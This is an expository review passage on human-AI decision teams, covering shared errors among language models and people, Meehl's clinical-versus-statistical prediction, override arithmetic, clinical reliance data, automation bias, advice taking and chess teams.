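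Guo and colleagues also tested the threshold on data, mainly Steyvers and colleagues' images. The 2,153 pairs below it gained 4.2% on average, while the 1,847 pairs at or above it gained 0.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper describes 4,000 pairs made from 145 people and 20 models, but pairing every person once with every model gives only 2,900.) Ordinary theory predicts the same pattern without any threshold, since the gain shrinks gradually as the correlation rises. The gradual decline and the advice to estimate the error correlation before building a team still hold, but the universal cut-off does not.

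### Errors that language models share

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors concerns language models, and it shows that a second model is a poor substitute for an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

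Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula as Clemen and Winkler to calculate how much such overlap reduces the value of combining models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the vote was worse than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

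Results from other subjects are similar. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between their patterns of right and wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates the group's knowledge, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess.

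Combining models from different developers reduces shared mistakes only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from how often each model was wrong.

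In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a much higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). On that definition, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. The figure is a fair guide to how little averaging the three models' forecasts would help, but it overstates how far the models share biases.

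Spiro suggests that models make overlapping mistakes because developers train them on much of the same internet text, refine them with similar human feedback, and build them on similar designs. The study could not separate these causes. The mistakes may also overlap because some cases are hard for every model, and Kohli tried to measure this effect. Sorting the sentence pairs by difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the vote's actual score and what independent models would have scored, or 14% with a finer sorting. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human readers disagreed. A pair that is easy for people but hard for every language model would count as easy, so these percentages may understate the role of hard cases.

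### Errors that people and models share

For a human-machine team, the errors that models share with each other matter less than the errors a model shares with the person. People and models clearly share some. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave both everyday reasoning problems and found that small changes in wording, sometimes to a single word, affected their accuracy in similar ways. Spiro found that people and models had similar biases across subjects before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five subject categories, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

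Other results show that people and models only partly share the same difficulties. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human answers were wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people and models had opposite strengths. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while 18 models were right on 98% of the mathematical questions and 83% of the image questions. Human agreement did not predict whether models would succeed on the final set of questions, but the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hardest, which makes any relationship difficult to detect.

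The few direct measurements suggest a modest overlap between people's mistakes and machines'. Shi and colleagues' figures for questions about AI safety imply an error correlation of about 0.39 between committees of people and the model. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, some of which used simulated machines, the counts imply correlations between 0.01 and 0.37. Seeing the machine's answer first can make a person's errors more like the machine's, but the clinicians in those studies answered before they saw it.

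The clinical teams with the lowest correlations were not consistently the ones that achieved synergy, which suggests that shared errors were not the main obstacle. The three teams that achieved it had correlations of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.36, and the four that did not had correlations of 0.04, 0.16, 0.35 and 0.37. In the study with a correlation of 0.04, radiologists judging knee scans were right and the machine wrong in 14% of judgements, but the radiologists' final decisions were still less accurate than the machine's.

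## Second explanation: the weaker member cannot tell when the stronger one is wrong

The radiologists judging knee scans could have beaten the machine but did not. Doing so requires a person to recognise, in each disagreement, whether the machine is wrong, and that person is often less accurate than the machine. Psychologists studied this problem decades before machine learning, with statistical formulas in place of machines.

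### The formula and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of predicting what will happen to people. In clinical prediction, a professional reads someone's file, often interviews them, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was roughly as accurate as the professional or better. Nearly all the studies concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, so Meehl was wary of generalising further.

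The professionals usually had more information than the formula used. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a University of Minnesota study in which counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students. The clerk applying the formula used two numbers, each student's rank at school and one aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality, interest and aptitude tests, and had interviewed each student. The clerk's predictions had a correlation with the real grades of 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women. The counsellors' correlations were 0.35 and 0.69, not significantly different, so the extra information did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

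Meehl accepted that people sometimes know something that should override a formula. In his broken-leg example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows about his injury should ignore the prediction. Meehl thought professionals believed they had found such a case far too often. A broken leg is a fact that anyone can check, and it settles the prediction almost by itself. When clinicians depart from a formula, the reason is more often an impression from an interview or a theory about the patient's personality, which feels just as decisive but is much less reliable.

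Another study in the book suggests that the professionals could see what mattered in a case but could not combine that information into a good prediction. Skilled judges read notes of clients' first interviews and rated several specific features of each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same notes, their predictions were worthless, and they did not agree with one another.

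These studies compare the person with the formula, so they show which is more accurate but not how well the two would do as a team. One of Meehl's examples did test a team. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than a formula with two inputs. The other three were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant. The formula did help the poor predictors among them match the good ones, so the result was augmentation without synergy.

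Meehl saw the weaknesses in his evidence. Some studies tested a formula on the same people whose data had produced it, which overstates its accuracy. Most did not report each clinician's results separately, so the average could have hidden an exceptional clinician. But he also warned that the best clinician in a study might be only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of equally mediocre guessers.

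Later evidence favoured formulas over clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a new preface to his book, Meehl wrote that the clinician was more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies. In many of the rest, neither was clearly more accurate.

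### When an override pays

Meehl's worry about seeing too many broken legs has a simple arithmetical form. Call it an override when the person keeps her own answer against the machine's. Let *t* be the share of the opportunity in which she overrides, so that she is right to do so, and *f* the share of the risk in which she overrides and is wrong. If the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, then

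team − machine = tΩ − fR,

team − person = (1 − f)R − (1 − t)Ω.

The first line is positive when her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones, which means *t*/*f* must be greater than R/Ω. In the example of 100 cases, the opportunity Ω is 14 and the risk R is 24, so she must be more than about 1.7 times as likely to override the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. If she cannot tell the difference, *t* equals *f* and each override has a 37% chance of being right, so the team does worse the more she overrides.

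Assume that she suspects the machine to some degree in every disagreement, and that her suspicion follows a bell curve with a higher average when the machine is wrong. The quality of her suspicion is the probability that she is more suspicious of a randomly chosen machine error than of a randomly chosen correct answer. The table shows how high that quality needs to be for two ways of acting on her suspicion. In the middle column, she treats herself and the machine as equally likely to be right before she weighs her suspicion. In the last column, she takes into account that the machine is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, and overrides it only when she is more likely than not to be right.

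| Quality of her suspicion | Team score if she treats both as equals | Team score if she allows for the machine's record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| 64% | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| 76% | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| 92% | 88.0 | 88.3 |

At 64% she has some insight into the machine's errors. If she treats the machine as an equal, she overrides it about 18 times in 38 and the team does worse than the machine alone. If she allows for its record, she overrides it about 5 times and gains a little over half a point, where a perfect selector would gain 14. This second approach is roughly Meehl's advice to override seldom, and its small gain shows that a weak sense of the machine's errors helps little even when someone uses it perfectly.

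The last column never falls below 80. Someone who knows that the machine is better and that she can't spot its errors will follow it. So poor recognition of errors explains why a team does no better than its machine, but a team that does worse must also be overriding the machine too often. Either the person doesn't know how she compares with the machine, which is likely when nobody tells her the right answers, or she knows and doesn't act on it.

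### Seven clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues call the same condition, that correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones, Human Correction. Algorithmic Correction means that when the team adopts the machine's answer over the person's, the person is wrong more than half the time. Their main theorem is that a team which keeps every answer on which the person and the machine agree achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold. Algorithmic Correction alone is enough if the person is the better member, and Human Correction alone is enough if the machine is.

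The theorem is close to an accounting identity. The team's score differs from the machine's only where the two give different answers, so

team − machine = (correct overrides − mistaken overrides) + (shared errors corrected − correct shared answers abandoned).

If a team keeps every shared answer, the second bracket is zero and the theorem restates the subtraction. A more general version in the paper allows the second bracket to be nonzero. The conditions help show afterwards where a team gained or lost, but they cannot predict whether a doctor will recognise the machine's errors.

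Their seven clinical data sets are more informative because they include the counts. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer, and then made a final decision. Five of the machines were simulated and two were real.

| Data set | Machine | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Team | Overrides when the doctor was right | Overrides when the machine was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
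| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 | 238 of 284 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 | 102 of 173 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 | 649 of 1,025 |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 | 350 of 534 |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 | 345 of 519 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 | 9 of 47 |
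| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 | 251 of 1,078 |

Only the last three of the seven teams achieved synergy. In those three, the doctors alone were better than the machine alone, while in the other four the machine was better. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split by relative skill in their pooled experiments.

The knee scans are the clearest case of doctors failing to tell when the machine was wrong. The radiologists overrode the machine in 91% of the disagreements where they were right and 84% of those where they were wrong, so its advice hardly affected them either way. They made 202 correct overrides and 238 mistaken ones, so they would have done better to accept the machine's answer every time. Overrides by the doctors looking for small-bowel lesions were almost evenly split, with 336 correct and 350 mistaken.

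In the ulcerative colitis study, the doctors overrode the machine correctly 494 times and mistakenly 345 times, but this shows only that the team beat the machine. The doctors were the better member, so for synergy the team had to beat them too. The doctors switched to the machine's answer correctly 174 times and mistakenly 141 times, a net gain of 33 in more than 4,300 judgements. Where both had first given the same answer, the doctors corrected 52 errors and abandoned 15 correct answers, a slightly larger net gain of 37. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the case twice, and Campagner and colleagues report no comparison with doctors who reconsidered without a machine.

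They explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages doctors from correcting it, but the counts fit this poorly. In all four studies, the doctors kept about 85% or more of their correct answers when the machine disagreed. The doctors lost accuracy mainly because they also kept most of their wrong answers. With knee scans, the radiologists gave up only 21 correct answers for the machine's wrong ones, but kept 238 of the 284 wrong answers that the machine would have corrected.

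Doctors overrode the two real systems in only 19% and 23% of the disagreements where the machine was right, compared with 59% to 84% for the simulated ones. One possible reason is that a real program tends to fail on images that look unusual, which gives a doctor something to notice, whereas researchers can place a simulated error on any image. But the studies also differed in their doctors, their tasks and how they presented the advice, and the X-ray study used just 12 images. If simulated errors are harder to spot, experiments with simulated machines will underestimate what doctors can do with real ones.

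All these counts describe only what the doctors did, so we can't tell from them whether a doctor who wrongly overrode the machine had no way of knowing better or ignored good reason to doubt herself.

### Honest probabilities are not enough

Peng and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem, which is about fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities, shows that some of the difficulty would remain even if both members were perfectly honest about their doubts and neither was stubborn. For any rule that does not simply follow one member, their proof shows how to construct a case where the rule fails. A small example constructed this way shows what the members are missing.

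| Cases | Right answer | Machine's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 40% | 62.5% |
| 20 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | Yes | 100% | 62.5% |

The machine cannot tell the 30 cases from the 20. Of these 50 cases, 20 are "yes", so it gives each a 40% chance of "yes" and is perfectly calibrated. The person cannot tell the 30 cases from the 50. Of these 80 cases, 50 are "yes", so she gives each a 62.5% chance and is also perfectly calibrated. The machine alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70.

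The machine and the person disagree on the 30 cases in the top row, and the person is slightly more confident. A team that follows the more confident member answers "yes" and gets all 30 wrong, for a score of 70. A team that averages the probabilities gets 51%, so it also answers "yes" and scores 70. Yet the two members together have enough information to get every case right. In this example, the correct answer is always "no" when the machine gives 40% and the person gives 62.5%, and a team with a record of past cases would soon notice this.

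Without such a record, no rule is safe. Suppose the team decides to answer "no" whenever it sees 40% and 62.5%. In a different set of 31 cases, that same pair of probabilities could always mean "yes":

| Cases | Right answer | Machine's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 40% | 62.5% |
| 15 | No | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | No | 0% | 62.5% |

Both members are calibrated here too, but now the person gets 25 right, the machine gets 21, and the team that answers "no" also gets 21. In both sets the team only matches the weaker member. To make the team score below both members, Peng and colleagues mix cases in which the rule overrules one member with cases in which it overrules the other. For example, if we add to the first 100 cases another 100 in which the person and the machine have swapped places, each member scores 150 out of 200, and a team that follows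 the more confident one scores 140.

A team can still safely follow a calibrated member who is certain, so Peng and colleagues suggest putting one member in charge and letting the other overrule it only when completely certain. The team can then never do worse than the member in charge. If the machine were in charge of the first 100 cases, the person would overrule it on the 20 where she is certain, and the team would score 100.

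Being very sure is not enough to justify overruling the machine. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure on each of 1,000 cases and, because she is well calibrated, is wrong on 50. If the machine disagrees with her on exactly those 50, she is wrong in every disagreement. Hunches from an interview are not enough either, but Meehl's broken leg is, or nearly is, because it settles the outcome whatever else is in the formula.

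Peng and colleagues prove only that every rule fails in some situations, not that such situations are common. They also assume that the rule uses only the probabilities, while a doctor can look at the scan again and ask what might have misled the program. Their result concerns the share of right answers. If the team instead states a probability and is scored by squared error, as is usual in forecasting, the plain average is never worse than the worst member, though it can still be worse than the best.

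### When the same confidence means different things

In the constructed cases, the members' errors are related in a way that makes confidence a poor guide. Confidence is a much better guide when their errors are unrelated, but it can still mislead a pair whose members differ greatly in skill. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed this with pairs of people in *Optimally interacting minds*. Each person saw two brief displays of six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

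The researchers measured each person's sensitivity *s*, which is higher the less noise there is in what the person sees. In the model that fitted best, a person's confidence is the strength of the evidence she sees divided by her own typical noise, and the pair goes with whoever is more confident. The pair's sensitivity is then

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The pair's predicted sensitivity exceeds the better member's, s₁, only if s₂/s₁ is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When one partner is less than about 0.4 times as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than its better member, even though both report their confidence honestly.

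The loss arises because, when both partners see the same faint difference, the one with noisier vision is more often wrong at any given level of confidence. An ideal pair would discount that partner's confidence in proportion to her lower sensitivity, and would reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²). The table applies both formulas to a contrast at which the better member is right 84% of the time.

| Weaker member's sensitivity relative to the better one's | Weaker member alone | Pair that follows the more confident | Ideal pair |
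|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 80% | 85% |
| 0.41 | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 92% |

Following the more confident partner is almost ideal when the two are similar in ability, but it does harm when one is much weaker. Even an ideal pair would gain little in that case, because the weaker partner has so little to add.

Bahrami and colleagues tested the prediction in four experiments. In the first, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities were more sensitive together than their better members were alone. In the second, they secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials, to both on others and to neither on the rest. Eleven pairs outperformed their better members when the partners had equal noise, but not when only one had it. When the weaker member's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger member's, most of the joint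 results were worse than the stronger member's alone.

In the third experiment, partners learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, not how sure they were. The 14 pairs did no better than their better member. In the fourth, 11 pairs could talk freely but never learned the right answers, and they did beat their better member. This suggests that these pairs needed to know who was surer on a given trial, and that knowing who was usually right was not enough.

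The 0.4 figure may not apply as a rule to human-machine teams. The participants in the second experiment did not know about the added noise, which changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so they could not learn whose confidence to discount. Someone who works with the same program for months and finds out when it was wrong could learn this. A program's stated confidence may also be on a different scale from a person's.

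The figure is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the partners' noise is unrelated. If the noise has a correlation of ρ, the same derivation gives a minimum ratio of √(2 + 2ρ) − 1. At a correlation of 0.4, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues found between people and image classifiers, the weaker member must be at least two-thirds as sensitive as the stronger. If a machine is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, the ratio of their sensitivities is 0.62. If they follow whichever of them is more confident, they will be right about 83% of the time when their noise is unrelated, but only 79% when the correlation is 0.4. The gap between chess programs and even the best players is far wider than the gap between the machine and the person in this example.

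## Third explanation: people follow advice and reject it at the wrong times

A doctor who wrongly overrides a machine may have had no way of knowing better. But in some experiments, participants used advice badly even though they could check it against instruments they knew to be accurate, or had already seen that the adviser was better than they were. These experiments support the third explanation, that people waste the potential for synergy by relying on advice too much or too little.

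### Measuring reliance

On yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how often people accept advice that contradicts their own answer. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it, and 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates. One question in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is when the Suez Canal opened. The person first estimates 1905, and the adviser estimates 1830. If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between her estimate and the adviser's, which is a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so she is 16 years off. The average of the two estimates would have been less than two years off.

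### Following an aid that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a basic flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

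Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. They could therefore have caught every error by checking the gauges and map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and only one student followed none. Yet students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

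The aid still improved the students' overall score, from 83.7 to 88.7 events out of 100. But someone who always followed the aid's recommendation would have scored 88. Compared with that, the students lost five points on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and gained 5.6 on the 12 that it did not. The aid produced augmentation but almost no synergy, in a task where a perfect score was possible. The totals are approximate, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, while ordinary events required the right button.

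Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were students. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that experts are susceptible too. They argue mainly that when someone has several tasks at once, the manual tasks compete for attention with monitoring the automation. A pilot who expects an aid to monitor the gauges will look at them less often, and so will miss what the aid misses. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome this, and that teams are affected as well as individuals. In Skitka's second experiment, likewise, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

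Attention explains missed events well, but Skitka's first experiment supports it only partly. The students with the aid did not track the target better than those without it, as they should have if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. The two groups also reported as much effort and difficulty as each other. Following a wrong instruction is harder to interpret, because a student might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance", arguing that it groups together several mechanisms and that favoured remedies such as training do not address all of them.

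### Keeping one's own answer

People who get numerical advice from others usually adjust their own estimates too little. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them each of their answers next to another student's and let them revise, with a bonus for accuracy. Since the advisers were fellow students drawn at random, it was sensible to average the two answers, which would give the advice a weight of 0.5. The mean weight was only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave the advice less weight on average than their own estimates. The advice made them more accurate, but less so than it could have. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting.

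Yaniv attributes this discounting to people being able to recall the reasons for their own estimate but not see the adviser's reasons. This fits his finding that more knowledgeable students, who had more reasons to recall, discounted advice more. But it is probably not the whole explanation. *Context of advice* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped people's own estimates with the advice. People then discounted their own original estimates, so merely believing that an opinion is someone else's seems to make people give it less weight.

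Discounting a peer's advice sacrifices fairly little accuracy. If two people are equally good and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the variance of the error, and giving the peer's advice a weight of 0.27 still cuts it by 39%. The loss is much greater when the adviser is better, for example when a machine's typical error is half the person's, both are unbiased and their errors are unrelated.

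| Weight of advice | Error variance (person alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 1 (machine alone) | 0.25 |

If a person gives the machine's advice a weight of 0.27, her error variance falls to about half what it was, but it is still more than twice the machine's. To beat the machine, she has to give the advice a weight between 0.6 and 1. Always averaging the two estimates gives the advice a weight of 0.5, so even a person open-minded enough to do that would do worse than the machine.

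People also seem to adjust too little for how much evidence supports advice. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give others' opinions roughly the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. A person who treats a program trained on many thousands of cases as one more opinion would make a similar mistake.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Under-reliance might be worse with machines if people hold a machine's errors against it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Depending on their group, participants first saw how well the model did on 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. Everyone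 then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

The model was the better choice, since its predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the participants who had seen the model do better, the effect was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test it.

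Participants had some reason to lose confidence in the model. In the first experiment, those who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own gave almost equal ratings, 2.63 and 2.66. Seeing the model's errors may simply have corrected an inflated expectation. But the participants' own errors were larger and hardly reduced their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster also bet on the human, which cost them money on average.

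The harsh reaction may not be limited to machines. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people revise an adviser's reputation asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Some participants read that the estimate was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. The weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when they forecast songs' popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to predict one of the results expected people to prefer human advice.

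The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies compared the machine with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues compared it with other people's advice, while participants in most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had to choose between the machine and themselves. Someone can trust a machine more than a stranger and still trust herself more than either. Consistent with this, Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant.

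Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on what they have seen it do. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants usually chose the model over themselves if they had seen no results. Participants became less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, even when the alternative was another person. Visible errors do not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment with logic problems in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. According to *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divide about equally. Many move towards the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many others do not. The evidence does not support the claim that people generally dislike algorithms, or that they generally like them.

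Even the participants who showed "appreciation" in Logg and colleagues' study relied on the algorithm too little. The figure of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, and the true weight was 164. Such an average deserves far more weight than one person's guess, but participants who were told it came from an algorithm still gave it less than half the weight in their final estimates. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

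### Why more trust, or less, is not enough

Aversion and appreciation are both general attitudes, and a general attitude cannot produce synergy. In the example of 100 cases, where the machine scores 80 and the person 70, the machine is right on 24 of their 38 disagreements. Let *r* be the share of those 24 on which the person accepts the machine's answer, and *w* the share of the other 14 on which she accepts it. If she keeps every answer that the two share, the team's score is

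56 + 24r + 14(1 − w) = 70 + 24r − 14w.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 78.8 |
| 90% | 70% | 81.8 |

When the two rates are equal, the score is 70 + 10*r*, which rises from the person's score to the machine's but never passes it. To beat the machine, she has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

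The team needs a difference between the rates to beat the machine, but a difference may not be enough. In both of the last two rows the difference is 20 points, but only one of the teams beats the machine. With a difference of that size, she has to accept more than 52% of the wrong advice for the team to beat the machine. This amounts to Meehl's advice to override rarely. In the last row she overrides the machine about seven times and is right about four times.

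Campagner and colleagues' data on doctors reading heart traces show how much the overall rate of accepting advice can matter. The doctors accepted 41% of the right advice that contradicted them and only 14% of the wrong advice, but they scored 66%, below the machine's 70%. If both rates had been 50 percentage points higher, the doctors would have scored about 72%.

Persuasive wording could raise both rates together. *Trust is a two way street*, summarising research on advice, notes that people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. If a language model words its right and wrong answers equally fluently and confidently, its users have no reason to become more selective and may just accept more of both. In the example, moving from 60% and 40% to 80% and 60% raises the team's score from 78.8 to 80.8, because the machine is the better member. If the person scored 80 and the machine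 70, the same change would lower the team's score from 78.8 to 76.8. So confident wording can help users who are less accurate than the model and harm those who are more accurate. To help both groups, the model would have to sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

### Copied errors

These calculations assume that the person forms her own opinion before she sees the machine's. If she sees the machine's answer first, she may never form her own. She might look only for signs that support the machine's answer, or stop looking once she finds nothing against it. She then makes the same errors as the machine.

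Skitka's experiment isolates this effect because both groups faced the same six events, which the aid did not announce. Students without the aid missed 3% of them, so as an independent check they would have caught nearly everything the aid overlooked. Students with the aid missed 41%, even though they had the same gauges, so the aid made them less able to correct its omissions.

In the example of 100 cases, suppose the person copies the machine's answer on some randomly chosen cases and judges the rest independently. A supervisor then sees both answers.

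| Cases she copies | Her score | Cases only she gets right | Perfect selector | Shared answers that are right | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 14 | 94 | 90% | 0 |
| Half | 75 | 7 | 87 | 84% | 0.46 |
| All | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 1 |

Copying half the time makes her more accurate, so an employer who tracked only her score would think the machine had improved her work. But it also halves the number of cases in which she could correct the machine, to seven. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. An answer she shares with the machine is right 90% of the time when she judges independently, but when she copies everything, it is no more reliable than the machine's answer alone, and a patient would be mistaken to take it as a second opinion.

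People who copy a machine's answers therefore share its errors. If a doctor's errors correlate strongly with a program's, the same scans may be difficult for both, or the doctor may have seen the program's answer first. In most of the comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, participants saw the machine's output before they had made up their minds, so we can't tell from their final answers which of its errors they would have caught on their own. To find out, researchers have to record people's answers before showing them the machine's, or compare people who see the machine's answers with people who never do.

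## Does a person still add anything when the machine is far stronger? The record in chess

Chess players began to team up with programs in the late 1990s, when the best programs were about as strong as the best people. They kept doing so while the programs pulled far ahead, so the record shows what happens to a team when one member keeps improving and the other does not. Chess also has a good measure of strength. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

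1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 40 points is worth a score of 56%, and a lead of 600 is worth 97%. Stockfish, a free chess program, has an estimated rating above 3,500, and no person has reached 2,900. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the size of the gap is approximate.

### León and the first freestyle tournament

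World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match he played the next year in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running a chess program during the games, a format Kasparov called "advanced chess". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributes the draw to the programs catching both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled his advantage in calculation.

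The match at León could not test for synergy, because no program played alone and ten games are too few to measure much. It does suggest that a shared aid narrows the gap between two people, as the formula did for the poorer predictors among Meehl's counsellors.

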